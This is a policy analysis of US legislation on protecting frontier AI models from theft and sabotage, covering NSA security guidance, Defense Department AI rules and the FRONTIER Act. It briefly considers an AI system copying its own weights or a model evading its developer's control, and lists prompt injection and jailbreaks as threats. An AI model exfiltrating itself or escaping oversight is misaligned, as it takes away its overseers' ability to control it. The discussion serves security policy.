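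The last phrase is probably there because of DeepSeek. A company that distills a model sends it many questions through the same interface that paying customers use, and trains a new model on the answers. Whether this is theft under the bill depends on the word "replication". The new model behaves like the original, which looks like replicating a technology. But it has its own weights and perhaps its own architecture, so one could argue that the distiller has taken none of the listed components. The original model would also have to be dangerous enough to count as covered, and an ordinary chatbot might not be. The definition creates no criminal liability and only determines what the NSA has to write about. Given the sponsors' announcement, the agency would almost certainly have included distillation.

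H.R. 3919 defines "threat actors" as "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors capable of technology theft". Unlike S. 5616, it specifies the kind of attacker, so a playbook limited to ordinary criminals would not comply. The bill is aimed at attackers in the top two of RAND's five levels.

The definition excludes some thieves. An employee who copies weights to sell them is not "highly resourced", though one working for a foreign intelligence service would fall under the bill, because the bill lists insiders as a means of theft. An AI system that copies its own weights to another server does not obviously fit either. The definition is not limited to foreigners and, read literally, includes a large American company that steals a competitor's designs.

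### The contents of the playbook

The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would write the playbook, which would have to include five elements:

1. The vulnerabilities of advanced AI data centers and developers, especially those that ordinary computer systems do not have or have in a milder form.
2. The components and information that would most help a thief to develop covered AI, including insights about training, inference (running a trained model) and engineering.
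3. Strategies to detect, prevent and respond to cyber threats.
4. The levels of security, "if any", that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI.
5. An analysis of how the government would be involved at those levels, including a description of a hypothetical project to build covered AI in "a highly secure governmental environment".

The strategies for private developers concern only "cyber threats". The bill mentions protecting weights, vetting staff, controlling access and counterintelligence by name only when it describes the government project. If the NSA did the minimum, it could therefore advise companies only about their networks and keep the rest for a project that might never exist. The bill's general instruction to defend against "technology theft", which includes theft by insiders, makes this less likely but does not clearly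 rule it out.

The question about government involvement is unusual for a cybersecurity bill. It allows for the possibility that no private company can reach the highest levels of security alone, as RAND had suggested about SL5. The NSA could have answered that there is no such level. It could also have recommended help that falls well short of a takeover. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND report, described some of the possibilities:

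- **Testing.** Government teams can attack a developer's systems to find weaknesses, using classified knowledge of how states operate. CISA once spent eight months on such an exercise against a federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three.
- **Vetting.** The government could check a developer's employees for links to foreign intelligence services. It has screened workers at chemical plants and ports for links to terrorism.

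Government security testing and security clearances would both be difficult to provide on a large scale. Mitch and colleagues noted that CISA's testing team had shrunk in early 2025 and that the agency responsible for clearances had a large backlog. Developers may also not want government testers inside their networks.

For the hypothetical project, which goes much further, the NSA would have to describe how the government could build the most dangerous systems itself or have them built under its protection. It would have to consider at least the protection of weights, security clearances, counterintelligence and emergency plans. The bill would not authorize a site, a budget or construction. Writing such a plan in advance makes sense because a government that moves AI development into secure facilities will probably do so in a crisis, when it has little time to work out how to vet hundreds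 of researchers. The vetting might be the hardest part, because only US citizens can get full clearances, according to Mitch and colleagues, and American AI research depends heavily on people born abroad. A project that excluded many of the best researchers could fall behind even if it was very secure.

The bill includes a "rule of construction", an instruction to courts and agencies about how to read it. Under this rule, nothing in the element on levels of security authorizes or requires "any regulatory or enforcement action" by the government. If the NSA concluded that some models needed federal oversight, no agency could treat that conclusion as permission to oversee them. The rule addresses a reasonable worry developers could have, that a plan for a government project makes one more likely.

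The rule covers only that one element, not the hypothetical project or the protective strategies. An order to "develop strategies" gives the NSA no power over a private company even without such a rule. A lawyer would therefore have only a weak argument that Congress must have meant the other elements to authorize something because it did not write a broader rule. The rule was probably more useful for winning votes than for limiting the NSA. In *Review*, a post on a blog about chemical plant security, Coyle (2025) thought the lack of regulatory authority and new spending removed much of what might worry Republicans.

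### Readers, consultation and deadlines

The NSA could put its detailed methods and intelligence assessments in a classified annex, because a list of the components most worth stealing would help thieves. The unclassified part would contain "general guidelines and best practices". The NSA would also have to send Congress a final report on the playbook, with an unclassified version for people in the private sector, a version for the public and, if needed, another classified annex.

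The bill does not say how developers would get access to the classified material, which would probably be the part they could not find elsewhere. Some companies, such as Google, already handle classified information, but Mitch and colleagues warned that newer labs may lack the facilities to do so. Employees with clearances also cannot share what they learn with colleagues who lack clearances, which is a problem if those colleagues run the servers. One solution is a "tearline", a short declassified summary that warns of a threat without revealing how the government learned of it.

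To write the playbook, the NSA would have to interview experts, hold roundtables, visit places where companies develop AI and review the industry's safety and security policies. It would choose which "prominent" developers and researchers to consult. The stated purpose is to "assess and anticipate the capabilities" of advanced systems. The bill does not direct the NSA to ask developers what the measures would cost or which ones they had tried and abandoned, though these subjects would presumably come up.

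H.R. 3919 exempts these meetings from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires outside advisory committees to meet in public and keep open records. Companies are more likely to discuss their weaknesses in private, but the public would be less likely to find out if companies had talked the NSA out of recommending something expensive.

The NSA would also have to work with a federally funded research and development center, which a private organization runs for the government. The center would need to have studied how to secure AI models from "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors", a phrase that also appears in the bill's definition of threat actors. The description fits RAND, which runs several such centers, although the bill does not name it.

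The NSA would report its progress to the two intelligence committees within 90 days and deliver the final report within 270 days. S. 5616 had set no deadline for its security standards. But H.R. 3919 would not require the NSA to update the playbook after the first edition, even though attack methods and models change quickly.

### The Senate version

Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced S. 3202. Both sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which received the bill. Their announcement, Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, called H.R. 3919 companion legislation. The two bills differ in many places, although companion bills often have identical texts. For example, the Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), drops the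 word "playbook", which FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* kept using.

| | H.R. 3919 (June 2025) | S. 3202 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's task | Develop strategies | Develop and disseminate guidance |
| Harm | Theft | Theft or sabotage |
| Attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | The same, with a focus on foreign ones |
| Where to look for weaknesses | AI data centers and developers | AI technologies and their supply chain |
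| Strategies | Detect, prevent, respond | Identify, protect, detect, respond, recover |
| Named protective measures | Only for the hypothetical government project | For covered AI in general |
| Levels of security that need government involvement | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical government project | Yes | No |
| Research partners | One federally funded center | Such centers, national laboratories, university centers |
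| Other agencies to consult | None named | Bureau of Industry and Security, CAISI, Homeland Security, Defense |
| Industry documents to review | All kinds | Publicly available ones |
| Exemption from the advisory committee law | Yes | No |
| Rule against reading it as regulation | For one element | None |
| Reports | 90 and 270 days | 180 and 365 days |

The most important addition in S. 3202 is sabotage. H.R. 3919 is about keeping secrets, while S. 3202 also covers the "integrity" and "availability" of AI systems, meaning that nobody has tampered with them and that they work when people need them. Gladstone AI's findings suggest that a rival that cannot steal a model may still gain by destroying it, corrupting its training data or shutting down the data center.

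The "supply chain" in S. 3202 includes models, the computers that train and run them, data, software frameworks and other components, which would direct the NSA's attention to suppliers as well as developers. It does not include know-how. H.R. 3919 would have the NSA identify the "core insights" that would most help a thief, while S. 3202 would have it identify only the elements of the supply chain that would most help one. S. 3202 does include algorithmic insights in its definition of technology theft, but that definition matters for only one item in its list of protective measures.

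That list is still an improvement for private developers. The guidance would have to include procedures to protect weights, ways to reduce insider threats, network access controls and counterintelligence. The senators took nearly all of these from the House's description of the government project, deleting the project but keeping its security measures as guidance for everyone. They left out the contingency and emergency plans, although their announcement still promised "contingency plans". A plan for recovering from an attack may amount to much the same thing.

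Their announcement did not explain why they had dropped the two elements on government involvement. Without them, the bill is easier for companies to support, and the NSA has less to write even though its deadlines are later. But S. 3202 would not require the NSA to tell Congress what companies cannot do alone, even if the agency believed that only the government could protect some models from a foreign intelligence service.

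The Senate bill does more to get the guidance to its users, because it requires the NSA to disseminate the guidance and to prepare classified material for briefing "service providers", a term the bill does not define. Cloud companies that host models would probably qualify, and developers that sell access to their models might.

S. 3202 also has no rule of construction. In Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026), Coyle was surprised that the bill did not describe the guidance as "voluntary". He expected broad bipartisan support once someone clarified the point. The omission makes little legal difference, since guidance binds nobody by itself. However, the Defense Department could write contracts that require its AI suppliers to follow the NSA's guidance, as it already requires some contractors to follow NIST SP 800-171.

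### Is advice enough?

The NSA could already publish advice without a new law. In April 2024 it issued guidance on deploying AI systems securely, and in May 2025 it joined other agencies in issuing guidance on protecting AI data. The bills would have required it to write, by a deadline, about the theft of the most advanced systems and to report to Congress.

Existing security guidance left a gap that the playbook could fill. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's middle security levels, SL2 to SL4, with five existing security documents, including the NSA's 2024 guidance. Several of the measures had no explicit standard, including monitoring how software interacts with stored weights and regularly trying to steal the weights as a test.

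Unlike a company's own researchers, the NSA has classified intelligence, so it could tell developers whether a state is targeting them and how. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical data that companies can get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. CSET also saw a use for government intelligence and suggested building on existing channels. One is CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which has already run exercises on AI incidents.

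Guidance is also faster than regulation and easier to correct. An agency that writes a binding rule usually has to propose it, take comments and prepare for lawsuits. NIST's voluntary standards are slow too, because the agency tries to reach a consensus. Mitch and colleagues warned that a standard written too quickly could lock in an approach before anyone knows what works best. Mistaken advice does less damage, since a developer that knows better can ignore it.

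Another argument is that companies will be more open with an adviser than with a regulator. Mitch and colleagues thought developers might refuse government testing because it could expose weaknesses and lead to more scrutiny. This is a good reason not to let the NSA fine the companies it advises, but a weaker reason to have no binding rules, because another agency could enforce them, as under S. 5616.

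All of these arguments depend on the assumption that developers mainly lack knowledge. Some do want it, and Anthropic asked the government in March 2025 to develop technical standards for AI security. But strong security also costs money and slows research, and advice does nothing to reduce a careful developer's fear of falling behind its rivals. The playbook would help a developer that wants to stop state attackers but does not know how, though it would do very little to persuade one that already knows how but does not want to spend the money.

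Neither bill would show which kind of developer is more common. The NSA would report on how it wrote the guidance, but it would not have to find out whether anyone followed it. A few years later, members of Congress would not know whether the guidance had worked. They could have fixed this without regulating anyone, for example by having the NSA survey developers and report anonymized results.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expected voluntary information-sharing between AI labs and the government to prove insufficient as the downsides of transparency grow. It also wrote that the private sector lacks national security expertise, which is a reason to involve the NSA with or without a mandate.

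Mitch and colleagues rated four approaches to AI security. They gave government-enforced standards a "high" for both the level of security and the likelihood that companies would comply, and gave voluntary collaboration a "low" for both. The ratings were reversed for sparing industry from burdens. These ratings are judgments informed by interviews with 17 people and a study of security regimes in other industries. All of those regimes had requirements that someone checked, so none shows how well advice works on its own. The voluntary collaboration they rated was also more ambitious than either bill, because it included testing, staff vetting and intelligence-sharing.

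In their example of an enforced regime, developers would register their models and submit security plans, inspectors would visit, and government testers would try to break in. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day. They acknowledged that such a regime could hurt small companies, that officials might lack the expertise to keep the rules up to date, and that companies might do only the minimum. They would let developers choose how to meet the toughest requirements, since there is no consensus yet on the best defenses against state attackers.

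This last concession suggests that the two approaches are not really alternatives. Before a regulator could require protection against foreign states, someone would have to work out what that protection consists of, and the NSA is probably the best-qualified agency to do it. Coyle hoped that the playbook would be a starting point for requirements in "a future, less regulatorily constrained, Congress". But neither bill makes such requirements more likely. They do not oblige Congress to reconsider after a certain date, or the NSA to report if advice stops being enough.

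The government can also compel companies even if the bills contain no mandate. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Trump administration called in 2026 for a voluntary program, headed by the NSA, to evaluate the cyber capabilities of frontier models before release. Then, on June 12, it used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The order restricted who could use the model and did not address how well Anthropic protected the weights. But it shows that an administration worried enough about a model can find a way to act against its developer, who may then have less warning and less say than under a statute.

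## What Congress enacted in December 2025, and what has followed

On December 18, 2025, President Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 (Public Law 119-60), which includes a much shorter version of the NSA playbook. That version, Section 6601, directs the NSA to write security guidance against the theft of AI by hostile states, but it sets no deadline, requires no report to Congress and does not mention model weights. Sections 1512 and 1513 cover the AI that the Defense Department uses and buys. Of the three sections, only Section 1513 could force a developer to protect its weights, and only if the developer wants to do business with the department.

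### How the playbook reached the defense act

The House Intelligence Committee put the playbook into its annual intelligence authorization bill, which authorizes spending by the intelligence agencies and sets rules for them. Rick Crawford, the committee's chairman, introduced the bill, H.R. 5167, on September 8, 2025, and the committee sent an amended version to the full House on November 28. Section 411 of the House's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) repeats most of H.R. 3919, including its definitions, the five required elements and the hypothetical government project.

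The committee extended the NSA's deadline for a progress report from 90 to 180 days, and for the final report from 270 days to a year. It also told the agency to consult other departments where appropriate, and named the same four bodies as S. 3202. It removed emergency plans from the description of the government project.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on its own bill, S. 2342, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), lists no playbook. Section 607 of the bill would instead have had the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center set up a research test-bed where frontier AI companies and outside researchers could work with the agency on security.

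Congress then included the intelligence bill in the defense act as Division F. Section 6601 looks like a compromise between the two committees. The guidance comes from the House, although the wording is closer to S. 3202. The only part of the Senate committee's test-bed that seems to remain is a clause letting the NSA provide computing resources to organizations it works with.

### The text of section 6601

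Section 6601 adds a function to the AI Security Center's list in the previous year's intelligence act. Under U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, the NSA's director has to do three things in developing the guidance:

1. Identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, with a focus on cybersecurity and on problems peculiar to protecting AI from theft or sabotage.
2. Identify the parts of the AI supply chain, or of the "development or product lifecycle", that would help a hostile state make progress in AI or compromise AI systems.
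3. Identify strategies for dealing with hostile states' cyber threats, from finding weaknesses to recovering after an attack.

| | Section 411 of H.R. 5167 | Section 6601 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | "Nation-state adversaries" |
| Harm | Theft | Theft or sabotage |
| Model weights | Named in the definition of theft and in the government project | Not mentioned |
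| Levels of security that need government involvement | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical government project | Yes | No |
| Developers | The NSA must consult some of them | The NSA may work with them |
| Federally funded research center | Required partner | Not required |
| Exemption from the advisory committee law | Yes | No |
| Reports to Congress | 180 days and one year | None |
| Public version | Required for the final report | Not required |
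| Rule against reading it as regulation | For one element | None |

The act covers a narrower set of attackers than either playbook bill. A criminal syndicate with a large budget was a "threat actor" under section 411, but it is not a nation-state adversary unless it works for one. Dishonest employees and AI systems still seem to be excluded, as they were in H.R. 3919. The NSA can probably still write about defenses that work against all of these attackers, but the act directs the agency's attention to foreign governments and does not define which ones count as adversaries.

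Section 6601 is vaguer than section 411 about what the guidance should protect. Section 411 listed models, weights, architectures and core algorithmic insights as things that someone could steal, while section 6601 refers only to AI "technologies" and adds no definitions. The omission of weights probably matters little, because the NSA could hardly write about AI theft without discussing them. The phrase about the development lifecycle may help with know-how, because it can cover how a company trains a model as well as the resulting file. Section 6601 is also less clear about whether distillation counts as "technology theft" than section 411, which mentioned replication and the exploitation of public interfaces.

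The next section of the act, Section 6602, does mention weights, but it directs intelligence agencies to promote the sharing of certain AI components with one another, "including models and model weights", whether an agency built them or bought them. Sharing saves money, but it also creates more copies to guard, and RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes finding a less guarded copy. When sharing, the agencies must protect intelligence sources and methods, but the section does not require them to protect a developer's commercial secrets in the same way.

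Congress also cut the part of S. 3202 most useful to private developers, the list of protective measures that the guidance had to cover. The third item in section 6601 covers strategies against only "cyber threats", so the NSA could leave out bribery, planted employees and break-ins, as it could have under H.R. 3919.

The loss of the two elements on government involvement, which S. 3202 had also dropped, is more serious because they would have given Congress a chance to learn from its own experts whether voluntary advice could ever be enough against the attackers it named.

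Section 6601 sets no penalty for developers that ignore the guidance. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) classifies the section as applying mainly to the government. Congress removed the element on levels of security, along with the rule against reading the text as regulation, which applied only to that element. The remaining text gives the NSA no power over private companies and describes their cooperation as voluntary.

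### How anyone would know whether the NSA has acted

Under the act, the NSA's director "shall publish" the guidance, but the public might not see it. The director may share it "at unclassified or classified levels" with whichever agencies, researchers and companies seem appropriate, so a classified document sent to a handful of developers would satisfy the section. Updates to the guidance are optional.

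Section 411 would have kept H.R. 3919's division into a classified annex and an unclassified part for the industry. Section 6601 lets the director decide whether to divide the material this way, so a start-up without cleared staff might receive none of it.

The NSA also has no deadline, although Congress set deadlines elsewhere in the same part of the act. Section 6604, which bans the Chinese developer DeepSeek's application from the intelligence agencies' most sensitive systems, gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days, until February 16, 2026, to write the first standards. Nearby provisions on biotechnology have 90-day deadlines. The sponsors of the playbook had wanted a final report within nine months or a year, and either deadline would have fallen before the end of 2026.

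The intelligence committees can still use hearings and private briefings to ask the NSA about its progress, and they control the agency's authorization. Congress can also be more forceful. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found many reporting requirements in the Senate's version of the next defense bill, along with limits on officials' travel until they meet set objectives. A similar clause for the guidance would give the NSA a reason to finish it. Without one, the agency can put the guidance behind any work that has a deadline.

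Even if the NSA regards its September 2026 warning about distillation as part of its work under section 6601, developers would still need advice on protecting the weights themselves.

### Section 1512: the department's own AI

Section 1512 gives the Defense Department much firmer instructions than section 6601 gives the NSA. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the secretary of defense had 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI. The policy must cover AI systems and applications, and the models used in national defense.

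The section describes threats by method and does not name an attacker. The policy has to address:

- tampering with a model, or hiding malicious code in the file that stores it
- leaks of data
- prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads
- jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards
- attacks through suppliers
- model extraction, which means reconstructing a model or its abilities by sending it many queries.

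Model extraction is the item on the list closest to the theft of a model, and it overlaps with distillation. The list does not mention copying the weights from a server, but the policy must also require cybersecurity measures throughout a system's life, which should include protecting stored files. A list of methods has an advantage over the wording of section 6601 because it applies equally to a spy, a criminal and a dishonest employee.

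The department also had to review its AI security practices and report to the Armed Services committees of both chambers by August 31, 2026. The report had to identify gaps, assess the risks of authorized and unauthorized AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern, and list any further powers or laws the department needed. That list could matter for model weights, because the department could use it to ask Congress for more authority if it found that a supplier's poor security kept it from protecting its AI.

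The department does not have to publish the policy or the report, so Congress can find out more easily than anyone else whether it met its deadlines. A missed deadline would have no automatic consequence, since the section does not suspend any program or withhold any money.

The duties Congress enacted in December 2025 fall on the secretary of defense and do not directly bind AI developers. They would affect a company only if the Defense Department changed the terms on which it buys AI.

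### Section 1513: the AI the department buys

Section 1513 is meant to change those terms. It calls for a cybersecurity and physical security framework for the AI that the department acquires, and it includes model weights among the things suppliers must protect. The department is to put the framework into its contract rules and contractor certification.

A requirement of this kind reaches a developer in several steps:

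1. The department decides what suppliers have to do to protect a model.
2. It turns the requirements into a standard clause in its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement. This usually involves publishing a proposal and taking comments, so it can take a long time.
3. Officials put the clause into contracts for AI. A developer can refuse to sign, but then it loses the sale.
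4. A developer that signs has to meet the terms for as long as the contract lasts. If the department requires certification, the developer also has to pass an assessment before it can win the contract.
5. If the developer falls short, the department can withhold payment, end the contract or choose another supplier next time. If the developer lied about its security, the government can sue it for fraud and seek three times its losses.

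The framework binds a developer only through a contract with the department. A company that sells only to businesses and consumers has no such contract, so it could train a more dangerous model than any the department uses and keep the weights on a poorly guarded server without breaching section 1513.

The clause would have the most effect if it covered every copy of the weights, wherever the developer keeps them. A company that installs a model on the department's servers may keep another copy on its own, and if the clause covers only the department's copy, a thief can take the other one and get the same model. Covering every copy would also improve security for the company's other customers. Suppliers would resist the broader version because it would let a single customer set the rules for their whole business, and some might avoid it by keeping a separate model for the government.

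Timing is also a limit, because the department acquires models that already exist, while a foreign intelligence service may be more interested in one that a developer is still training. A clause could require a supplier to protect its whole development environment, but that would go well beyond the product the department is paying for.

The department will decide how much security the framework requires. The existing certification program for defense contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, relies heavily on NIST SP 800-171, which RAND placed at SL3, so extending that program to AI would not provide enough protection against the states that section 6601 is about. The department could take stricter terms from the NSA's guidance, which is probably the most promising way to make advice binding without another act of Congress. But section 6601 does not require the NSA to write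 its guidance for use in contracts, and a contract clause can't easily refer to a classified document that many bidders are not allowed to read.

### The intelligence bill for 2027

The Senate Intelligence Committee returned to the subject in its next yearly bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615), which it sent to the full Senate on May 20, 2026. Two sections of the bill would help developers protect their models, but neither would require them to do so.

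Section 701 would have the NSA set up a three-year pilot program to share threat intelligence with AI companies. The agency could tell a company that a foreign state had entered its network, that someone was trying to sabotage its models, or that a foreign firm was extracting a model's abilities to copy them. The section addresses how to get classified information to people who can use it, a practical problem that the playbook bills largely ignored. The NSA would have to write procedures for lowering the classification of what it shares, which could include tearlines. Companies could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity.

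Any information that companies gave the government in return would be exempt from public disclosure and would keep its trade secret protection. This should make companies more willing to tell the government about break-ins. However, the public would learn less, and the bill does not require companies to report thefts.

The program would also be open only to companies that provide AI services or infrastructure to the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. Like section 1513, it would leave out developers without government customers, even though their weights could be just as valuable. The definition also requires a participant to be "a United States citizen", although the drafters clearly had companies in mind, since the rest of the section refers to participants' employees.

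The NSA could admit companies based partly on how mature their cybersecurity is. This makes sense for protecting intelligence, since a company with weak defenses might leak what the NSA tells it, but it could exclude the developers that most need a warning. The bill would also let the NSA consider whether a company is willing to get security clearances for more of its staff, which might help a newer company qualify.

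The committee took care to keep the program from becoming regulation. The program's intelligence-sharing channels "shall not establish standards, requirements, or best practices" for developing or deploying AI. The ban on best practices is surprising, because a warning is more useful with advice on how to respond. The NSA could presumably still give that advice in its section 6601 guidance, because the ban applies only to channels set up under the pilot.

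The NSA would have 180 days to start the pilot and would report to Congress 90 days before the pilot ended. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the report might not arrive until the spring of 2030.

Section 704 revives the test-bed from the committee's 2025 bill. The NSA would give private and academic researchers subsidized access to a secure environment for AI security research, where they could test commercial models before release if the developers agreed. The agency would share guidance based on the tests, to inform "voluntary vendor actions" against threats to the models or misuse by foreign actors. Testing could produce better advice than reviewing documents, because researchers would have tried the attacks. A test-bed that held several companies' unreleased models would be an attractive target, so a developer would want to know exactly where its weights were during the tests.

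Section 704 has two drafting problems. It would amend the same list of functions as section 6601, but its numbering does not properly account for the 2025 change. The list would have two paragraphs numbered 4, and the paragraph on guidance against theft would refer to the rules for the test-bed. The bill would also direct the NSA to use resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. Congress could easily correct both problems, but they suggest that the committee reused an older text without checking it against current law.

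The bill also deals with economic espionage and trade secrets, in sections 810 and 811. The government uses these two areas of law to prosecute people who steal from companies. Prosecution may deter an employee in California, but probably not a foreign intelligence officer.

### The defense bill for 2027

The intelligence bill may again have to pass as part of the defense act, which faced opposition in 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the act by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The full House passed it by only 219 to 206 on July 22, largely along party lines.

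In the Senate, a motion to begin debate failed on July 14 by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Senate Democrats voted against it, and that their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the size of the budget and military action involving Iran. Neither reason concerned AI security, but a proposal attached to a larger bill can stall because of a dispute about something else.

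The AI provisions that MeriTalk describes in the House bill concern the Defense Department's own systems. One would create a program to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development and procurement through everyday operation. If the department applied the program to suppliers, the theft of a model it had bought might count as an incident. But the program would track problems with the department's own AI, so it would be a poor substitute for a general requirement that developers report stolen weights.

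Another provision, in the version the House committee approved, would speed up the adoption of AI models on the department's platforms, including their security approval. This could bring more developers under section 1513, because more of them would have defense contracts. It could also pressure officials to accept weaker security terms, because demanding assessments take time that the department would be trying to save.

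By mid-October 2026, the House and Senate still had separate texts. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill. If the chambers do not agree on one version before this Congress ends, the bills will lapse, but sections 6601, 1512 and 1513 will remain in force.

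## The FRONTIER Act of 2026: published security plans, outside audits and theft reports

H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, would regulate private AI developers directly, whereas the defense and intelligence bills reach them mainly through advice and contracts. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. Larger developers would have to publish a plan that covers the security of their weights, follow it, and let outsiders check it. Every frontier developer would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours. Unlike S. 5616, the bill does not call for binding cybersecurity standards. It also does not specify how strong a developer's protection has to be.

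### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that she decided to act because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. On June 4, the two released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which covered jobs, education, fraud and research as well as frontier models. The bill they introduced seven weeks later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps only the part on frontier models.

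Both texts use the same words to require a large developer to describe its "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", but the provisions around that clause changed considerably.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Agency in charge | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
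| Federal rules on what a plan must contain | Optional | Required within 180 days |
| Developers that must hire a licensed auditor | Annual revenue above $500 million | Only the very largest |
| Federal report on whether weights are safe enough | Yes | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Emergency power to suspend a model | No | Yes |
| State laws overridden | Those that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Those on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date |

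The shorter deadline and compulsory rules make the bill stronger than the draft, but it lost useful provisions. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft called for a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, on whether existing protections for weights are sufficient. Congress still lacks that information. The bill also dropped the draft's whistleblower section, which would have helped because engineers are often the first to know that a company's security is worse than it claims.

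The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which has $15 million now, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The bill authorizes no money for the under secretary's office and only lets the office charge large developers for the cost of registering them.

### Which developers, models and risks count

The bill sorts developers into three tiers based on their own and their affiliates' finances over the previous 36 months. Developers in a higher tier have all the duties of the tiers below, plus additional ones.

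- A frontier developer is any company that has trained a frontier model or started to. It has to report thefts and publish a short report on each model it releases.
- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It also has to register, publish a security plan and hire an auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It also has to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" (IVO).

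A company counts as "large" only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on training but had no revenue would not qualify. It would have to report a theft but would not need a security plan, even though its weights might be more valuable to a thief than those of a company with a popular chatbot.

Under the bill, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. Models that a company uses only internally should count, which avoids a gap in S. 5616. A partly trained model probably does not count until it crosses the threshold, so the bill might not cover the theft of one copied just before that point.

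The under secretary has to review the threshold every two years and take better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but the bill only allows the under secretary to raise it.

The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things:

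1. Help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available.
2. Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

The June draft did not include the word "storage". That word connects the definition to theft, because a developer that stores a dangerous model on a poorly guarded server may be contributing to whatever a thief does with it.

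The definition leaves out the danger that worried the sponsors of the playbook bills, that a rival state would catch up. Although "property" includes intangible property, stealing a model worth $10 billion is not in itself a catastrophe under the bill, because the loss has to come from something a model does. An AI system that stole another company's weights on its own could therefore cause a "catastrophic" loss. A human spy who took the same file would not cause one unless a frontier model helped with the theft or later did further harm.

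### What the security plan has to contain

A large developer would have a year from enactment to publish its plan, or 90 days from the date it first qualifies, if that is later. The bill calls the plan a "frontier AI framework" and lists nine topics for it, including weight security, how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, and how it decides whether to release a model.

The clause on weights covers any unauthorized transfer, whether by a foreign spy, a dishonest employee or the model itself. It also covers unauthorized modification, including sabotage. It applies only to "nonpublic" weights, so it sensibly exempts models that a developer has published, unlike S. 5616. But because it protects only weights, the plan does not have to mention the training techniques behind them, and distillation would not count as a breach.

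A developer must publish its plan, "implement" it and "comply with" it, so its promises become enforceable. If a company says it encrypts all copies of its weights and then leaves an unencrypted copy on a test server, it has broken the law even if nobody takes the copy. A company that promised only passwords and staff training would find it much easier to comply.

The main safeguard against weak plans is the under secretary's duty to set "minimum requirements" for them. The office would have to issue these rules within 180 days and review them every year. The rules must "address" each of the nine topics, but the bill does not say how demanding they should be. A modest rule would require developers to describe their encryption and access controls, while a stronger one would require them to plan for an attack by a foreign intelligence service. Developers would probably challenge the stronger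 rule in court, arguing that Congress gave the office power over what the plans contain, not over how developers design their servers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, calls the rulemaking power "narrow".

The minimum requirements might also be difficult to enforce. According to the summary, plans have to conform to them, but the fines apply to violations of section 4, which creates the duty to publish a plan and never mentions the requirements. A court might well read the two parts of the bill together, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

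Plans must also explain how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted" practices. This requirement could give some force to voluntary documents, such as NIST SP 800-171 or the NSA's guidance under section 6601. It would help least against the strongest attackers, because experts disagree about how to stop them.

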